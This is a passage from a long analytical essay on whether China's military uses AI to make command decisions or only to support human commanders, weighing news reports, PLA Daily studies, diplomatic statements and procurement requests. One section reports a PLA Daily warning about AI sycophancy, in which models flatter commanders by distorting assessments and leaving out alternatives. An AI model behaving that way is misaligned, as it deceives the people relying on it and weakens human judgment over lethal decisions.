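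If 1,000 reports arrive and 20 of them are vital, an assistant that finds 18 of the 20 has a recall of 90 percent. If it also flags 180 useless reports, the commander has to read 198, and only 9 percent of them matter. Software that flagged every report would have a recall of 100 percent. The assistant also misses two vital reports, and one of those could be about the minefield. Neither recall nor speed measures whether the landing went better.

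News reports differ on whether the system has been deployed. *China deploys new battlefield AI in command tent. It outsmarts everyone*, a story copied by the aggregator 1001rss, opens with a scene in a command tent that turns out to be part of the simulation. CW Pakistan, citing the paper, reports that the team has already embedded the assistant in a command information platform "capable of supporting battalion-level operations". Elsewhere, the same article describes the assistant as actively integrated into "frontline military operations". The Defense Post writes only that China is testing the system.

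Embedding software in a platform is a step that many research programs never reach, but a team can do it with a copy of the platform in its own laboratory. "Capable of supporting" a battalion also doesn't mean that any battalion has the software. Neither CW Pakistan nor The Defense Post names a unit that uses the assistant, a date when it entered service or a contract to supply it. The evidence supports describing the assistant as a prototype that its designers have connected to command software, but it doesn't support the word "deploys".

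The assistant also continues older work. In 2022 Deng and three colleagues at the same university published *基于知识图谱的指挥员关键信息需求生成方法* in the same journal. They used a knowledge graph, which stores facts as a network of linked items, to generate a commander's critical information requirements, the military term for the facts he must have before he can decide. Huang's team apparently uses language models for much the same job. CW Pakistan calls the assistant an "autonomous command tool", but software for identifying the information a commander lacks is built on the assumption that he will make the decision, so Huang's paper slightly favors the human-command reading.

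### A general on automated decisions

In August 2026 Bloomberg reported on the two articles in *China Military Science*. Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, who heads the PLA's Army Engineering University, wrote one, and scholars from his university and the National University of Defense Technology wrote the other. InternetUA's *Китайські військові теоретики окреслили роль ШІ у війнах майбутнього* (2026) summarizes both articles in Ukrainian and credits Bloomberg.

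Zhu argues that the PLA must collect and analyze huge amounts of battlefield data so that commanders can see the situation in real time. He wants algorithms to produce the best plans and AI to automate decision-making in real time. He expects the contest over perception and judgment, which Chinese writers call cognitive warfare, to matter more than physical combat, so he wants the PLA to work with machines to stay ahead of an opponent in awareness, command decisions and psychological warfare. The other authors want the PLA to strengthen joint decision-making by people and machines, using algorithms and big data to help commanders process information and draw up plans.

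Zhu outranks everyone who wrote the other three papers, and his journal has more authority than a shipbuilder's. If he wants machines to make command decisions, that is better evidence for the autonomy reading than anything in the three technical papers. But the crucial phrase is a paraphrase that went from Chinese into English and then into Ukrainian. Chinese military writers commonly use *fuzhu juece*, "assisting decision-making", for decision support. A summary that drops "assisting" makes decision support look like decision-making by machines. Without Zhu's own wording, an analyst can't tell whether he would have machines choose targets, allocate radio frequencies or draft options.

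The companion article gives some reason to prefer a modest interpretation. Some of its authors work under Zhu and would be unlikely to contradict the head of their university in the same journal. They may have seen no conflict between automating decisions and helping commanders make them. The two articles may also concern different levels of command, with automation for fast tactical tasks and joint decisions for planning.

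In July Xi told a Politburo study session that the armed forces should make more use of autonomous technology and AI, so officers have good reason to write in favor of AI, whatever they think about human approval. Zhu's article is slight evidence for the autonomy reading if the paraphrase is accurate, and the companion article is slight evidence for human command. Both articles are proposals, and the summaries mention no system or test.

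InternetUA covered the same articles twice within a day, with a more confident headline the second time. According to the August 25 headline, Chinese theorists were outlining the role of AI in future wars. The next morning the site ran Сизов's *Китайські військові підтверджують провідну роль штучного інтелекту у майбутніх війнах* (2026), in which the Chinese military "confirms" AI's leading role.

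### Simulation, experiment and advice

Journalists made three kinds of error in these stories, and analysts who rely on the coverage can repeat them.

Reporters mistook a simulation for a deployment. Military software usually goes from a design to a laboratory trial, then to integration with other systems, a trial with a unit and finally regular service. The virtual commander was a design, at least as the paper's abstract describes it, and the battalion assistant had reached a laboratory trial and perhaps integration. The drone-defense software that Zhao and colleagues tested with real sensors and weapons was further along than either. A reporter needs evidence of regular service, such as a named unit that uses the system, before calling it deployed.

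They also mistook an experiment for a partnership. Sun and colleagues' three prompts show only that the researchers had access to Ernie and Spark. Anyone with an account can question a chatbot, and the company that runs it may never notice. A contract, a shared laboratory or an author on the company's payroll would be evidence of cooperation.

The most important error in the dispute over AI in Chinese military command is mistaking advice for a decision. Huang's assistant ranks information, and Sun's proposed program forecasts what may happen. In both cases a person still has to choose an action, which a headline about an AI that commands leaves out.

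Most of these errors make Chinese forces look more automated than the papers show, but the claim that China forbids AI from commanding makes them look less automated. Analysts who favor human command have as much reason to check that claim as their opponents have to check the word "deploys".

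## PLA Daily's insistence that commanders decide

The South China Morning Post reported, without citing a rule, that China forbids AI to command. However, authors in PLA Daily have written for years that the final decision belongs to a human commander. Most of the newspaper's readers serve in the PLA or the People's Armed Police, so these authors are writing more for Chinese officers than for foreign governments. Their articles are the strongest textual evidence for the human-command reading, and two studies have tried to analyze them quantitatively.

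### A year of theory articles

In *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), Takagi, a colonel in Japan's Ground Self-Defense Force, examined all of the roughly 370 articles on military theory that PLA Daily published in 2023. Because he included articles whether or not they mentioned AI, his sample shows how common the subject is in the newspaper's writing on military theory. He found it in 132 articles, or 36 percent. Of these, 40 discussed AI in military decision-making, 27 discussed unmanned weapons, 14 discussed operations to influence what people think, and 10 discussed battlefield awareness.

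Many authors expected AI to speed up commanders' decisions. Others wanted it to estimate an action's chance of success and suggest changes to risky plans. Some wrote that current AI can't fully replace people, so it should help them draft, simulate and improve plans.

Some authors go much further and expect AI to take on decisions in three phases. In the first, a commander might ask a language model about past wars that resemble his own. In the second, he gives the model guidance and it writes the reconnaissance plan, the firing plan or the whole operational plan. In the third, AI works through everything from planning to combat and dominates battlefield decisions. Takagi reports the argument that AI will probably reach this phase, because language models had already outscored 90 percent of candidates on the US bar exam and might surpass most commanders in the same way. The argument is weak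 because the bar exam doesn't test how well someone makes decisions while an enemy is trying to deceive him.

He also found authors who expect people to remain in charge of the battlefield for the foreseeable future. They think AI can approach human intelligence but not surpass it until a technological "singularity", meaning the point where machines overtake people in general, not Kania's battlefield singularity. Both predictions can be right if they describe different decades, and Li Minghai's article combined them in much the same way.

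Takagi disagrees with some American experts, who had suggested that Chinese theorists overlook AI's weaknesses. PLA authors wrote about drones that escape control, biased training data, accidental first strikes, and operations that move too fast for political leaders to keep up. Americans have much the same worries. Some PLA authors wanted to keep a human in the loop. Takagi concludes that the PLA knows it may be overestimating AI and is betting on it anyway, because its theorists expect new forms of war in which today's problems will no longer matter. One comparison in the articles is with the manure of London's 300,000 horses, which seemed an insoluble problem until cars replaced the horses. Takagi doesn't say whether the bet will succeed. He recalls that theorists of the 1920s wrongly thought bombers alone could win wars, but also that Germany developed its tank doctrine while tanks were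 still primitive.

"The PLA" in this answer may refer to two groups of people. If some authors worry about AI and others are enthusiastic, perhaps nobody has weighed the dangers and decided to go ahead. Takagi counts articles by topic, not by position, so he can't show how many of the forty on decision-making favor keeping the commander in charge, or how many look forward to the third phase.

Some of the reassuring claims also predate AI. The writers Takagi cites say that people will always be the decisive factor in war. In March 2023, a writer on the theory page of PLA Daily (2023) likewise claimed that people, not things, decide wars, in an article about people's war, Mao's doctrine of fighting by mobilizing the population. This claim is about what wins wars and leaves open who approves a shot, so an officer can believe it and still let a battery fire by itself.

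### Counting 57,000 articles

Lim's August 2026 study covers far more text. He collected more than 145,000 PLA Daily articles from January 2018 to June 2026 and used Chinese keywords to pick out about 57,000 that deal with AI, command or Party control. He then categorized these by searching their full texts for combinations of keywords and nearby phrases, not by hand or with a trained classifier. An article counted as asserting the commander's authority if it explicitly gave the final decision, or the responsibility for it, to a human commander. His examples include "the commander decides", "humans bear final responsibility" and "human-in-the-loop". He warns that the counts measure how often the newspaper uses a phrase or framing, not what each article means.

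| PLA Daily articles | 2018 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioning AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems | 967 | 2,513 | 2.6 times |
| Linking AI to command | no figure | no figure | "roughly tripled" |
| Asserting the commander's final authority | 45 | 153 | 3.4 times |
| Last group as a share of all AI articles | 4.7% | 6.1% | 1.3 times |

The 3.4-fold increase sounds like growing insistence, but most of it reflects growing coverage. If authors had made the claim as often per AI article in 2025 as in 2018, the count would have been

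45 × (2,513 / 967) ≈ 117.

Growth in coverage alone therefore explains 72 of the 108 extra articles, or two-thirds. Articles that link AI to command would be a better base, since a report on a food-delivery drone would not normally mention who approves a strike. If those articles exactly tripled, their growth explains 90 of the 108. But "roughly tripled" could also mean 2.7 times or 3.4 times, and at 3.4 times their growth would explain the whole increase. PLA authors who write about AI and command may be only slightly more insistent than they were in 2018, or no more insistent.

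Lim also claims, more modestly, that enthusiasm for AI has not displaced the message, and the figures support this well. If the army were preparing its officers to give up decisions, PLA Daily's editors might be expected to let the phrase fade, but they have not. The message also dates from the early years of the AI boom, so it isn't a recent answer to foreign criticism.

The method has a weakness on the most disputed point. An author who predicts that armies will move from "in the loop" to "out of the loop" uses both phrases, so a keyword search can easily mistake his prediction for support of human control. Suppose, using invented error rates, that such mistakes made up 10 percent of the hits in 2018 and 20 percent in 2025, when more authors were discussing autonomy. The corrected shares would be 4.2 and 4.9 percent, and most of the rise would disappear. Reading a hundred of the articles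 would help establish the real error rates, and this should be feasible because Lim offers his article-level counts on request.

Lim writes that whenever PLA Daily deals with command authority, it leaves the final say with the commander, but there are exceptions. Yuan Yun and two co-authors wrote in April 2019 that AI should have command authority in air, missile and network defense. In December 2025, scholars writing in the newspaper described decision-making as evolving toward a "human-out-of-the-loop" model. Lim doesn't report how many of the 153 articles give a decision to the machine. That number matters more than the total because an analyst needs to know how often PLA Daily's authors disagree.

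### Commitment and sincerity

Lim treats the pattern as evidence of institutional commitment, not of sincerity. The newspaper's articles show that the institution has repeatedly approved the same position without revising it, but they can't show that the people who authorize them believe it.

PLA Daily's insistence that commanders decide can have effects even if nobody believes it. A staff officer who objects to software that assigns fires by itself can cite years of articles in the Central Military Commission's newspaper, and a colleague who wants the software has to explain why they don't apply. But a newspaper's line is easier to abandon than a regulation, because editors can drop it without amending any rules. Lim contrasts the paper's commitment to human command decisions with Xi's removal of experienced commanders and with CSET researchers' suggestion that AI might make up for weak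 ones.

For the likelihood ratio, the 153 articles count as roughly one piece of evidence, because one editorial policy could have produced them all. Suppose an army committed to human command would certainly print the message, and an army moving toward machine decisions would print it half the time, to reassure its officers. The ratio is then 0.5, which moderately favors human command. Multiplying 0.5 by itself 153 times would wrongly give near certainty, because it treats the articles as independent.

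### "Autonomously", in the same newspaper

Gao and Chen's 2025 article about a live target list also appeared in PLA Daily and needed the same authorization. Wang and colleagues print the Chinese passage next to their translation, so readers can check what the system does "autonomously".

Gao and Chen use the ordinary term for decision support, *fuzhu juece*, and write that this system evaluates each weapon and the damage it would do. The verbs that follow (assign, link, close) have no subject of their own, so they are most naturally read as the system's actions too. *Zizhu*, "autonomously", modifies only "assign" and "close". So the system itself decides which weapon attacks which target.

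It is less clear whether the system also picks the targets or fires. The passage mentions the target list before the system and doesn't identify who issues the list, though it is most likely headquarters. Gao and Chen call their model one of "orders" and "dispatch", using *paidan*, a word familiar in China from ride-hailing apps. An officer might order a strike on a target and the software would pick the battery, just as a passenger orders a car and the app picks the driver. "Closing the kill chain" could then mean only connecting the sensor to the weapon, or it could include firing the weapon.

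The passage therefore supports the autonomy reading only on the matching of weapons to targets, because an army that wanted an officer to make every match would be less likely to print it. The passage is little evidence about who chooses targets or who orders fire, since the army would be about as likely to print it under either reading.

In August 2026 China unveiled an "intelligent strike planning system" for mass air strikes. According to Semafor's *China's military unveils AI system for coordinating air strikes* (2026), which relies on the South China Morning Post, it "helps" commanders and pilots prioritize targets and allocate resources. Much of what Gao and Chen's system does "autonomously" is also allocating resources. The newer system may leave more to people, or the two descriptions may use different verbs for similar software.

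Other articles in PLA Daily look more hostile to commanders than they are. In May 2021, a writer in PLA Daily (2021) complained that decisions based purely on commanders' experience had come to look "dull and slow". This criticism doesn't apply to a commander with good software, who no longer relies on experience alone. He wrote that the OODA loop took about three days in the Gulf War of 1991, three hours in Kosovo in 1999, 19 minutes in Afghanistan in 2001 and 10 minutes in Iraq in 2003, and that drones found and struck targets almost in real time in the 2020 fighting over Nagorno-Karabakh. These figures also weaken the argument that speed forces people out of decisions. By his count, the loop shortened by a factor of more than 400 between 1991 and 2003, before modern machine learning, and commanders still made the decisions.

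A PLA Daily article from May 2020 could mislead readers in the same direction. In a list of risks, its author wrote that human supervision might weaken greatly or even disappear, from tactics up to strategic decisions. Quoted without that context, this sounds like a forecast of machine command. The author also warns that automated strategic decisions could lead to devastating misjudgments, and he describes a prisoner's dilemma in which no great power dares to fall behind, so countries go ahead with unreliable systems. The autonomy camp can fairly cite the dilemma, because it explains how an army might end up with machines in control even though its own theorists fear that outcome.

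### Humans plan and AI executes

The fullest recent statement of the official position is an article of December 31, 2024, which The Star summarizes in *China’s military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025). The article's author wants machines to analyze data and suggest actions while "final decisions rest with human commanders". He argues that AI stays within the limits of its algorithms and is rarely original, that people can't see how it reaches its results, and that it can't reflect on its actions or take responsibility for them.

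Software could become more original and easier to inspect, which would weaken the first two objections but not the one about responsibility. An analyst who expects the PLA's position to change as the technology improves has to explain what would happen to that objection.

The author's formula for dividing the work, "humans plan and AI executes", could give AI more freedom than it appears to. If executing a plan includes firing, an officer could approve a plan for defending the port in the morning, and the batteries could fire all afternoon without further approval. The author seems to want more human control than that, since he adds that even autonomous missile defenses typically rely on human operators for the final decision. Yuan and co-authors wanted AI to make that decision, so the newspaper has published both views on the task where time pressure is greatest.

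*AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing's War Strategy* (2025), from the American think tank FPRI, describes a PLA that relies on AI-driven command, and cites a PLA Daily warning about autonomous battlefield decisions as an admission that this reliance is risky. Lim would count a similar warning as a commitment to human command. FPRI's interpretation has some basis, since editors have more reason to print warnings about reliance on machines if some officers are tempted by it. But the warning is direct evidence of what the newspaper's writers recommend, and only indirect evidence of what units do.

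*People's Navy*, the navy's official publication, has printed a similar pair of views in two articles that Andrew Erickson (2024) presents in translation. One, on the "cans" and "cannots" of military AI, describes its strengths but warns that it is no panacea. The other is about the advantages of unmanned forces.

### What China tells other governments

China's diplomats use similar language about human control, and the best-known example is about nuclear weapons. Joe Biden and Xi, meeting in Lima on November 16, 2024, affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Dawn reported that the official Chinese summary echoed the point. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement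 before (*On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, White House, 2024).

The statement covers only one decision. For everything else, the two leaders only called for developing military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner", which would allow almost any system. Mennesson and Harjani, in RSIS's *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability*, add that the statement is a political declaration and not a binding treaty, and that it doesn't limit AI elsewhere in nuclear command, such as in early warning and planning. If an AI system mistook a satellite launch for a missile attack and warned Xi that he had six minutes to respond, his choice would still satisfy the statement. For the same reason, Saltini and Pan (2024) argue in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* that managing these risks takes more than a person in the loop. They also note that the statement's wording echoes a document France,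 Britain and the United States had already submitted in talks on the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty.

Nobody has settled what the one decision includes. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2025) stresses that much depends on where each nuclear state thinks the decision begins, and finds that states interpret human control very differently. American and Chinese experts have tried to write a common glossary of AI terms, but Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025) reports that they have not agreed on one. It adds that the Chinese side has begun to define "meaningful human control", a term the Americans don't use.

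The Lima statement is nearly neutral in the dispute about command posts. Yuan and co-authors would give tactical air defense to AI but leave decisions about war to people, so a PLA that adopted their proposal could sign the statement without changing anything.

On March 11, 2026, Jiang Bin, a spokesman for China's defense ministry, made a broader statement when asked about reports that the Pentagon wanted unrestricted use of American companies' AI. In the Chinese text, he said that people must lead in military uses of AI (*you ren zhudao*). The ministry's English version adds that "all relevant weapon systems must be put under human control", a stronger clause that is missing from the Chinese. Xinhua's *'Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications'* (2026) repeated the clause for foreign readers. An analyst who read only the English would therefore credit Jiang with a promise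 about weapons that Chinese readers didn't see.

The translator didn't invent the clause. Li Chijiang, a Chinese arms-control official, used nearly the same words at an international summit on military AI, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. Neither China nor the United States joined the summit's declaration. Both Li and Jiang speak of "relevant" weapon systems, which lets China decide later which systems count. "Under human control" could also describe a battery that fires by itself while an officer watches, ready to intervene. Jiang objected to AI that "excessively" influences decisions about war, so he presumably accepts some influence.

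### When approval is only a signature

Even a sincere rule that the commander decides may not give him a real choice. Suppose software proposes 100 plans, of which 10 are bad. One commander approves all 100. A second rejects 10 at random and on average stops one of the bad plans. A third has the time and information to reject 7 of the 10 bad plans, and wrongly rejects 5 of the 90 good ones. Each of them makes the final decision. A simple measure of what their approval is worth is

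P(reject | bad plan) − P(reject | good plan).

This value is zero for the first two commanders and 0.70 − 0.06, or 0.64, for the third. When it is close to zero, approval is only formal, however firmly the regulations assign the decision to the commander. Analysts cannot distinguish the third commander from the first using either Takagi's topics or Lim's keywords.

The commander in the drone-defense trial had at most four seconds to choose, and nobody published the figures needed to tell whether that commander scored well or badly. Mennesson and Harjani write that operators in a crisis tend to defer to a machine's recommendation because it looks more precise and neutral than their own judgment, so an officer under pressure might score badly.

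Lim's rule for counting articles makes the problem harder to see, because it includes any article that gives the human either the final decision or the responsibility for it. An officer who approves whatever the software proposes is responsible for a decision he didn't make, and an army might find it useful to have him to blame.

Some PLA Daily writers have seen parts of this problem. In *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, Rong and Hu (2025) ask whether artificial general intelligence, meaning AI on a par with people, could ever have the authority to fire. Without that authority, they write, it would deter an enemy much less, but with it, machines would hold power over life and death. They conclude that AI "must remain subject to human control". But they also cite the historian Yuval Noah Harari's remark that computers don't need killer robots, because they can get humans to pull the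 trigger. A program that controls what an officer sees can largely determine what he approves. Hu, who designs wargaming systems, would know how much a commander depends on what is on the screen.

On June 9, 2026, PLA Daily warned about the opposite failure, in which the software defers to the officer. *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield* (Liu, 2026) describes the article, whose author warns that AI models tend to please their users, even when the users are plainly wrong. The models can therefore confirm a choice the commander has already made by distorting assessments and leaving out alternatives. The commander still decides, but the software falsely reassures him when he needs a check on his judgment. The warning slightly favors the human-command reading, since flattery is only a danger if the user's opinion affects what happens. It also shows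 that the author expects generative AI to be used in command, intelligence assessment and wargaming soon, if it isn't there already.

What the software does when the officer doesn't answer also matters. If he hesitates, software at the port that holds fire until he approves may let a drone through, while software that fires unless he objects may shoot down an airliner. PLA Daily's writers could describe either arrangement as giving the commander the final say.

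## PLA purchasing requests and the claim that AI will make up for weak officers

Purchasing documents seem a better place than newspapers to find out whether software holds fire or shoots when an officer doesn't answer, because a unit that buys the software eventually has to decide and a newspaper doesn't. *China's Military AI Wish List*, by Emelia Probasco, Sam Bresnick and Cole McFaul (CSET, February 2026), covers more than 9,000 of these documents. A month later, the same three researchers suggested in *Foreign Affairs* that the PLA might use AI as an alternative to weak officers. The documents are much better evidence of what the PLA wants to buy than of its reasons for buying it.

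### How CSET collected the requests

The PLA posted the documents openly between January 2023 and December 2024 because it wanted bids, especially from companies that had not worked with it before. Most were procurement announcements, notices of intent to buy, calls for price quotations or open tenders. CSET calls them all requests for proposals. Its researchers used keywords and a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, to pick out the AI-related requests from a larger set, and used the same model to translate them. The researchers then read a large subset themselves, consulting the Chinese originals, and focused on command, communications, cyber operations, surveillance and targeting.

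They defined "AI-related" broadly, to include hardware that could run AI and the collection of data that could train it. They couldn't tell whether "algorithm" in some of the space requests meant AI or ordinary orbital mechanics, and they included those requests. The Chinese word for "target" is also ambiguous, because engineers use it for any object that a camera detects. An analyst therefore can't treat the figure of 9,000 as a count of military AI projects, let alone of projects about command.

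CSET didn't count the requests by task, since many were too vague or covered several tasks. It also gives no references for those it quotes, because the documents are no longer online and it considers them sensitive. Readers can write to the researchers with questions, but they can't check CSET's quotations against the originals, which they can do with the Chinese passages that RAND prints.

### From world events to submarines

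Some of the requests concern judgments that a national leadership or a senior staff might make. One PLA buyer wanted a display of "major international and domestic events" that combined maps with locations taken from news reports, commercial suppliers and government sources. Another wanted software to tabulate when, where and how certain kinds of events happened and to predict where they would lead. CSET found interest in forecasting social unrest, political tension and natural disasters from news, social media and business data. Suppliers were to gather the data with "deep web crawling and big data mining".

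Other requests are closer to combat, such as those for software to recognize camouflaged soldiers, match sonar recordings to types of vessel, and help missiles tell targets from background clutter. American doctrine divides targeting into six steps: finding a target, fixing its position and identity, tracking it, selecting a weapon and the moment to use it, engaging the target, and assessing the damage. Most of the PLA targeting requests CSET found concern the first three steps, and a few concern the last.

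An officer's approval matters most at the two steps in between, which have the fewest requests. The PLA may not want software for those steps, or it may keep such work secret or give it to its usual suppliers. CSET found no requests for major weapons systems in the collection, and the PLA aimed many of the notices at new suppliers. CETC's main command software probably reaches the PLA by another route.

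### Who approves the output

Three of the requests come close enough to command to be worth examining one at a time.

In the first request, the PLA wanted software to help operational-level commanders, who run campaigns rather than single battles, with "programmatic planning" in response to major events. The commander is the user, so he presumably chooses among the plans. CSET doesn't say what happens next, such as whether the software sends out orders.

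The second was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. One officer would need more than 13 minutes to check 80 aircraft at ten seconds each, so the software would have to do most of the steering. The officer could still approve a single attack by the whole group. CSET doesn't report how many operators the buyer had in mind or whether the aircraft would carry weapons.

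The third request was for software that supports deep reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method in the drone-defense paper, and provides feedback on "human or agent scheduling". An agent is a program that pursues a goal by itself. The buyer apparently wanted a system in which either a person or a program could allocate the work. No other quoted request comes closer to the dispute over who decides. But the request also mentions simulation models, so the scheduling may happen only in a simulator.

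A fourth phrase, "low response latency", could mislead a reader looking for the argument from speed. It comes from a PLA request for a "collaborative tactical cloud" for fire support and reconnaissance. Latency is the delay in a network, usually a fraction of a second, and a buyer who wants to shorten it may still accept an officer who takes two minutes to decide.

PLA buyers sometimes specify a human role, most clearly in cyber defense. Some requests were for visualizations of network traffic that would help human operators notice anomalies and make better decisions. Others were for software that would automatically collect data on network activity and defend against a weakness it had found. An army could let software act on its own in this way without allowing the same for missiles, because wrongly blocking a connection rarely kills anyone.

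The PLA does not specify who approves a strike in any of the quoted requests. Either kind of army would make such requests, just as either would research faster targeting, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

### The case for substitution

The requests do show that the PLA wants help with decisions. Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul (2026), in *China’s AI Arsenal*, their Foreign Affairs essay, offer a reason, which Lim calls the substitution thesis. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

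1. China's leaders don't trust the PLA's chain of command.
2. The PLA's officers are weak and inexperienced.
3. The PLA is seeking software that assists and speeds up decisions.
4. Therefore the PLA's leaders want AI to make up for its officers.

The requests support the third premise well. They give much weaker support to the first, which the essay asserts without a source. For the claim about distrust, CSET's longer study cites *The Obstacles to China's AI Power* (2024), an earlier Foreign Affairs essay by Bresnick. A reader of all three texts might think that the procurement documents had confirmed the distrust, when Bresnick, one of the researchers, had already made the claim in his earlier essay. The purges are better evidence of distrust, although a leader can purge a capable general because he doubts the general's loyalty. *PLA Watch #27* (Morris, M'Ba and Ho, 2026) reports that the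 Party formally expelled another 16 senior officers in the autumn of 2026.

The researchers also state the conclusion with varying confidence. In the summary of the CSET study, they write that the PLA "views" decision aids as a way to compensate for its officers' perceived weaknesses. In the list of findings near the end, they write that it "may be particularly interested" in using them that way, and in Foreign Affairs that it "may be tempted" to use them as alternatives to its officers. The more cautious versions fit the evidence better, and an analyst who quotes only the summary makes the conclusion sound like a finding from the documents.

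Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. Armies buy decision aids because they have more data than their staffs can read. CSET names the American Maven system, Israel's Lavender and Gospel, and Ukraine's Delta as comparable efforts. Ukraine's officers have had years of combat, and they want this kind of software too. An army that trusts its officers is therefore about as likely to order it as one that doesn't. A request would be much stronger evidence if the buyer wanted to stop officers from overriding the software, or to supply it first to posts with the least capable commanders. CSET describes no request of either kind.

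Bresnick and colleagues contrast the PLA's temptation with the American requirement that AI systems involve "appropriate levels of human judgment", which compares a guess about Chinese behavior with an American rule. It would be fairer to compare the American rule with Chinese official statements, which also put people in charge, or to compare what the two militaries do in practice, though the purchasing requests provide little evidence of Chinese practice.

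### The "five incapables"

The second premise has the best Chinese evidence, because the PLA has criticized its own officers for years. *The Chinese Military Speaks to Itself, Revealing Doubts* (2019), by Blasko, a former US Army attaché in Beijing, explains the slogans it uses. He considers the "five incapables" of 2015 the most important. This slogan refers to "some" officers who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or deal with the unexpected. By the end of 2018, it had appeared in 163 PLA Daily articles. A related slogan, the "two inabilities", which Xi revived in 2013, had appeared in 169. It expresses doubt about the ability of officers at all levels to command a modern war and about the PLA's ability to fight one.

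The slogan was still in use in 2023. According to the Taipei Times (2023), that year's Pentagon report on the Chinese military listed the "five incapables" among the phrases the PLA was using to urge its units to improve.

Set beside the requests in the CSET study, the five complaints show where software might help.

| "Some" officers cannot | Closest request that CSET describes |
|---|---|
| Judge a situation | Displays of world events; software that merges data from many sensors |
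| Understand their superiors' intentions | None |
| Make operational decisions | "Programmatic planning" for operational-level commanders |
| Deploy troops | Help with allocating resources and coordinating different kinds of forces |
| Deal with the unexpected | Analysis of public sentiment online, to guide responses to unforeseen events |

The purchasing requests match the officers' weaknesses closely enough to make plausible the claim that AI will make up for them. We would also expect this match by chance, because commanders' work consists of judging, deciding and deploying, and almost any command software would fit at least one row.

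The PLA has tried to fix the "five incapables" through training. Blasko reports that it designed 17 large exercises in 2016 specifically to address them, and that all four services trained senior leaders on the same problems in the summer of 2018. He regards the slogans as a way of encouraging troops to work harder, and finds no sign that they are a trick to hide the PLA's strength from foreigners. But the aim of encouraging troops also gives PLA writers a reason to dwell on faults. In testimony to a US congressional commission, Blasko warned that readers who don't know the slogans may dismiss them as propaganda. The opposite mistake is to read a criticism of "some" officers as an official verdict on the whole officer corps.

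One of Blasko's examples suggests that new technology can cause the weakness that AI is supposed to fix. In 2018 a battalion with the PLA's newest tanks lost a training exercise. Its commander explained that his unit had studied what older tanks could do and didn't completely understand the new ones. Such a commander would also have to learn how to use a planning program.

### How weak the officers are

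Most PLA officers have never been in combat, according to 吳 (2026), in *美智庫細數中國6大軟肋*, a Taiwanese news report. China has not fought a major war since 1979, when it invaded Vietnam and did relatively poorly, as Ma (2026) notes in *China’s military suffers from 'peace disease' despite massive spending on weapons*. An officer who was 22 in that war is 69 now.

Both articles cover *Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026), a November 2026 study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. The title is the PLA's phrase for the bad habits of a long peace. The study draws on interviews with sailors, pilots and soldiers from the United States, Japan, India, Taiwan and other places who had dealt with the PLA directly. This makes it more useful as a check, because much other foreign criticism of the PLA repeats the PLA's criticism of itself. For instance, *Not 10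 Feet Tall*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, quotes the RAND researcher Timothy Heath, who cites Chinese media's harsh assessments of the PLA's joint operations and combat readiness.

Jones and colleagues expect the PLA to struggle in wartime with joint operations and with dynamic targeting, which means quickly finding, striking and checking unplanned targets. Decision software could help with both. They also list problems that have little to do with how well an officer thinks. A military commander shares authority with a political commissar, so the two may disagree during a battle, and better software for one of them wouldn't resolve the disagreement. Corruption may leave units with defective weapons.

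They set out to examine weaknesses, to balance studies of China's strengths, so the length of their list isn't a measure of how weak the PLA is. They also write that the PLA has improved in almost every area, and that the US military would also have serious difficulties in a war with a major power.

Other analysts disagree about how much the weaknesses matter. Wirth thinks that the PLA can't achieve real joint operations until a new generation of commanders takes over. *The PLA Is Intended to Fight and Win Wars* (Tirk 2026) replies that the more skeptical specialists' arguments don't reflect how the PLA has changed under Xi. According to *Latest Pentagon Report* (Erickson 2026), the Pentagon's December 2025 report found that the PLA was still making progress toward its 2027 goals despite the purges. The second premise, that PLA officers are weak, holds for combat experience, but the evidence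 as a whole supports something like "uneven, and untested in war" rather than "weak".

Xi's explanation for the PLA's weak officers fits poorly with the claim that AI will make up for them. *The People's Liberation Army* (2026), from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), finds that China's ability to build weapons may be outpacing its progress in leadership, training and doctrine. It reports that Xi blames these deficiencies on poor political education and prescribes more of it. He could order planning software as well, but if he thinks commanders are bad because they haven't understood the Party's theory, software is not the obvious remedy.

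### Lim's reply

Lim tested the thesis against his collection of PLA Daily articles and found almost no support for it. The newspaper's writers keep leaving the final decision to a commander. He writes that the newspaper shows what the military "tells itself", while procurement documents show what it is buying.

Takagi found PLA Daily authors who expect language models to outperform most commanders one day. This is a form of substitution, but they present it as progress rather than as a remedy for bad officers.

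The newspaper's silence about using AI to make up for incapable officers is evidence against the thesis, though weak. Defenders of the thesis can answer that purchases are a better guide to what an institution wants, because its newspaper prints only what it is willing to say, and no editor would tell officers that the leadership meant to replace them with software. This is partly right, and Lim himself warns against reading too much into silence. Yet the same newspaper printed the "five incapables" in 163 articles, so its editors plainly allow authors to call officers incapable. The remedy offered with the slogan was exercises and courses. If the leadership had settled on AI as the answer, one might expect more authors to make the connection, if only to say that software will help officers who struggle.

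The argument based on purchasing requests also claims too much. A request shows what one unit wanted, perhaps for a three-month trial, and not what Xi wants. The requests are also compatible with the PLA newspaper's position, because an army can buy planning software to support decisions while its newspaper insists that commanders choose the plan. The two would conflict only if the software were meant to replace the commander, and none of the requests CSET quotes gives that as the purpose.

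Lim thinks it likely that Xi hopes to compensate for weak commanders with AI, and describes this as a possible wager on Xi's part. But he objects that the PLA has never endorsed the idea, and that it would also fail because software that depends on officers' reports will inherit their falsehoods. If a frightened brigade commander reports that 95 percent of his launchers work when only 70 percent do, a program that allocates targets will assign him too many. Jones and colleagues likewise list falsified training certificates and fabricated logistics records among the PLA's problems.

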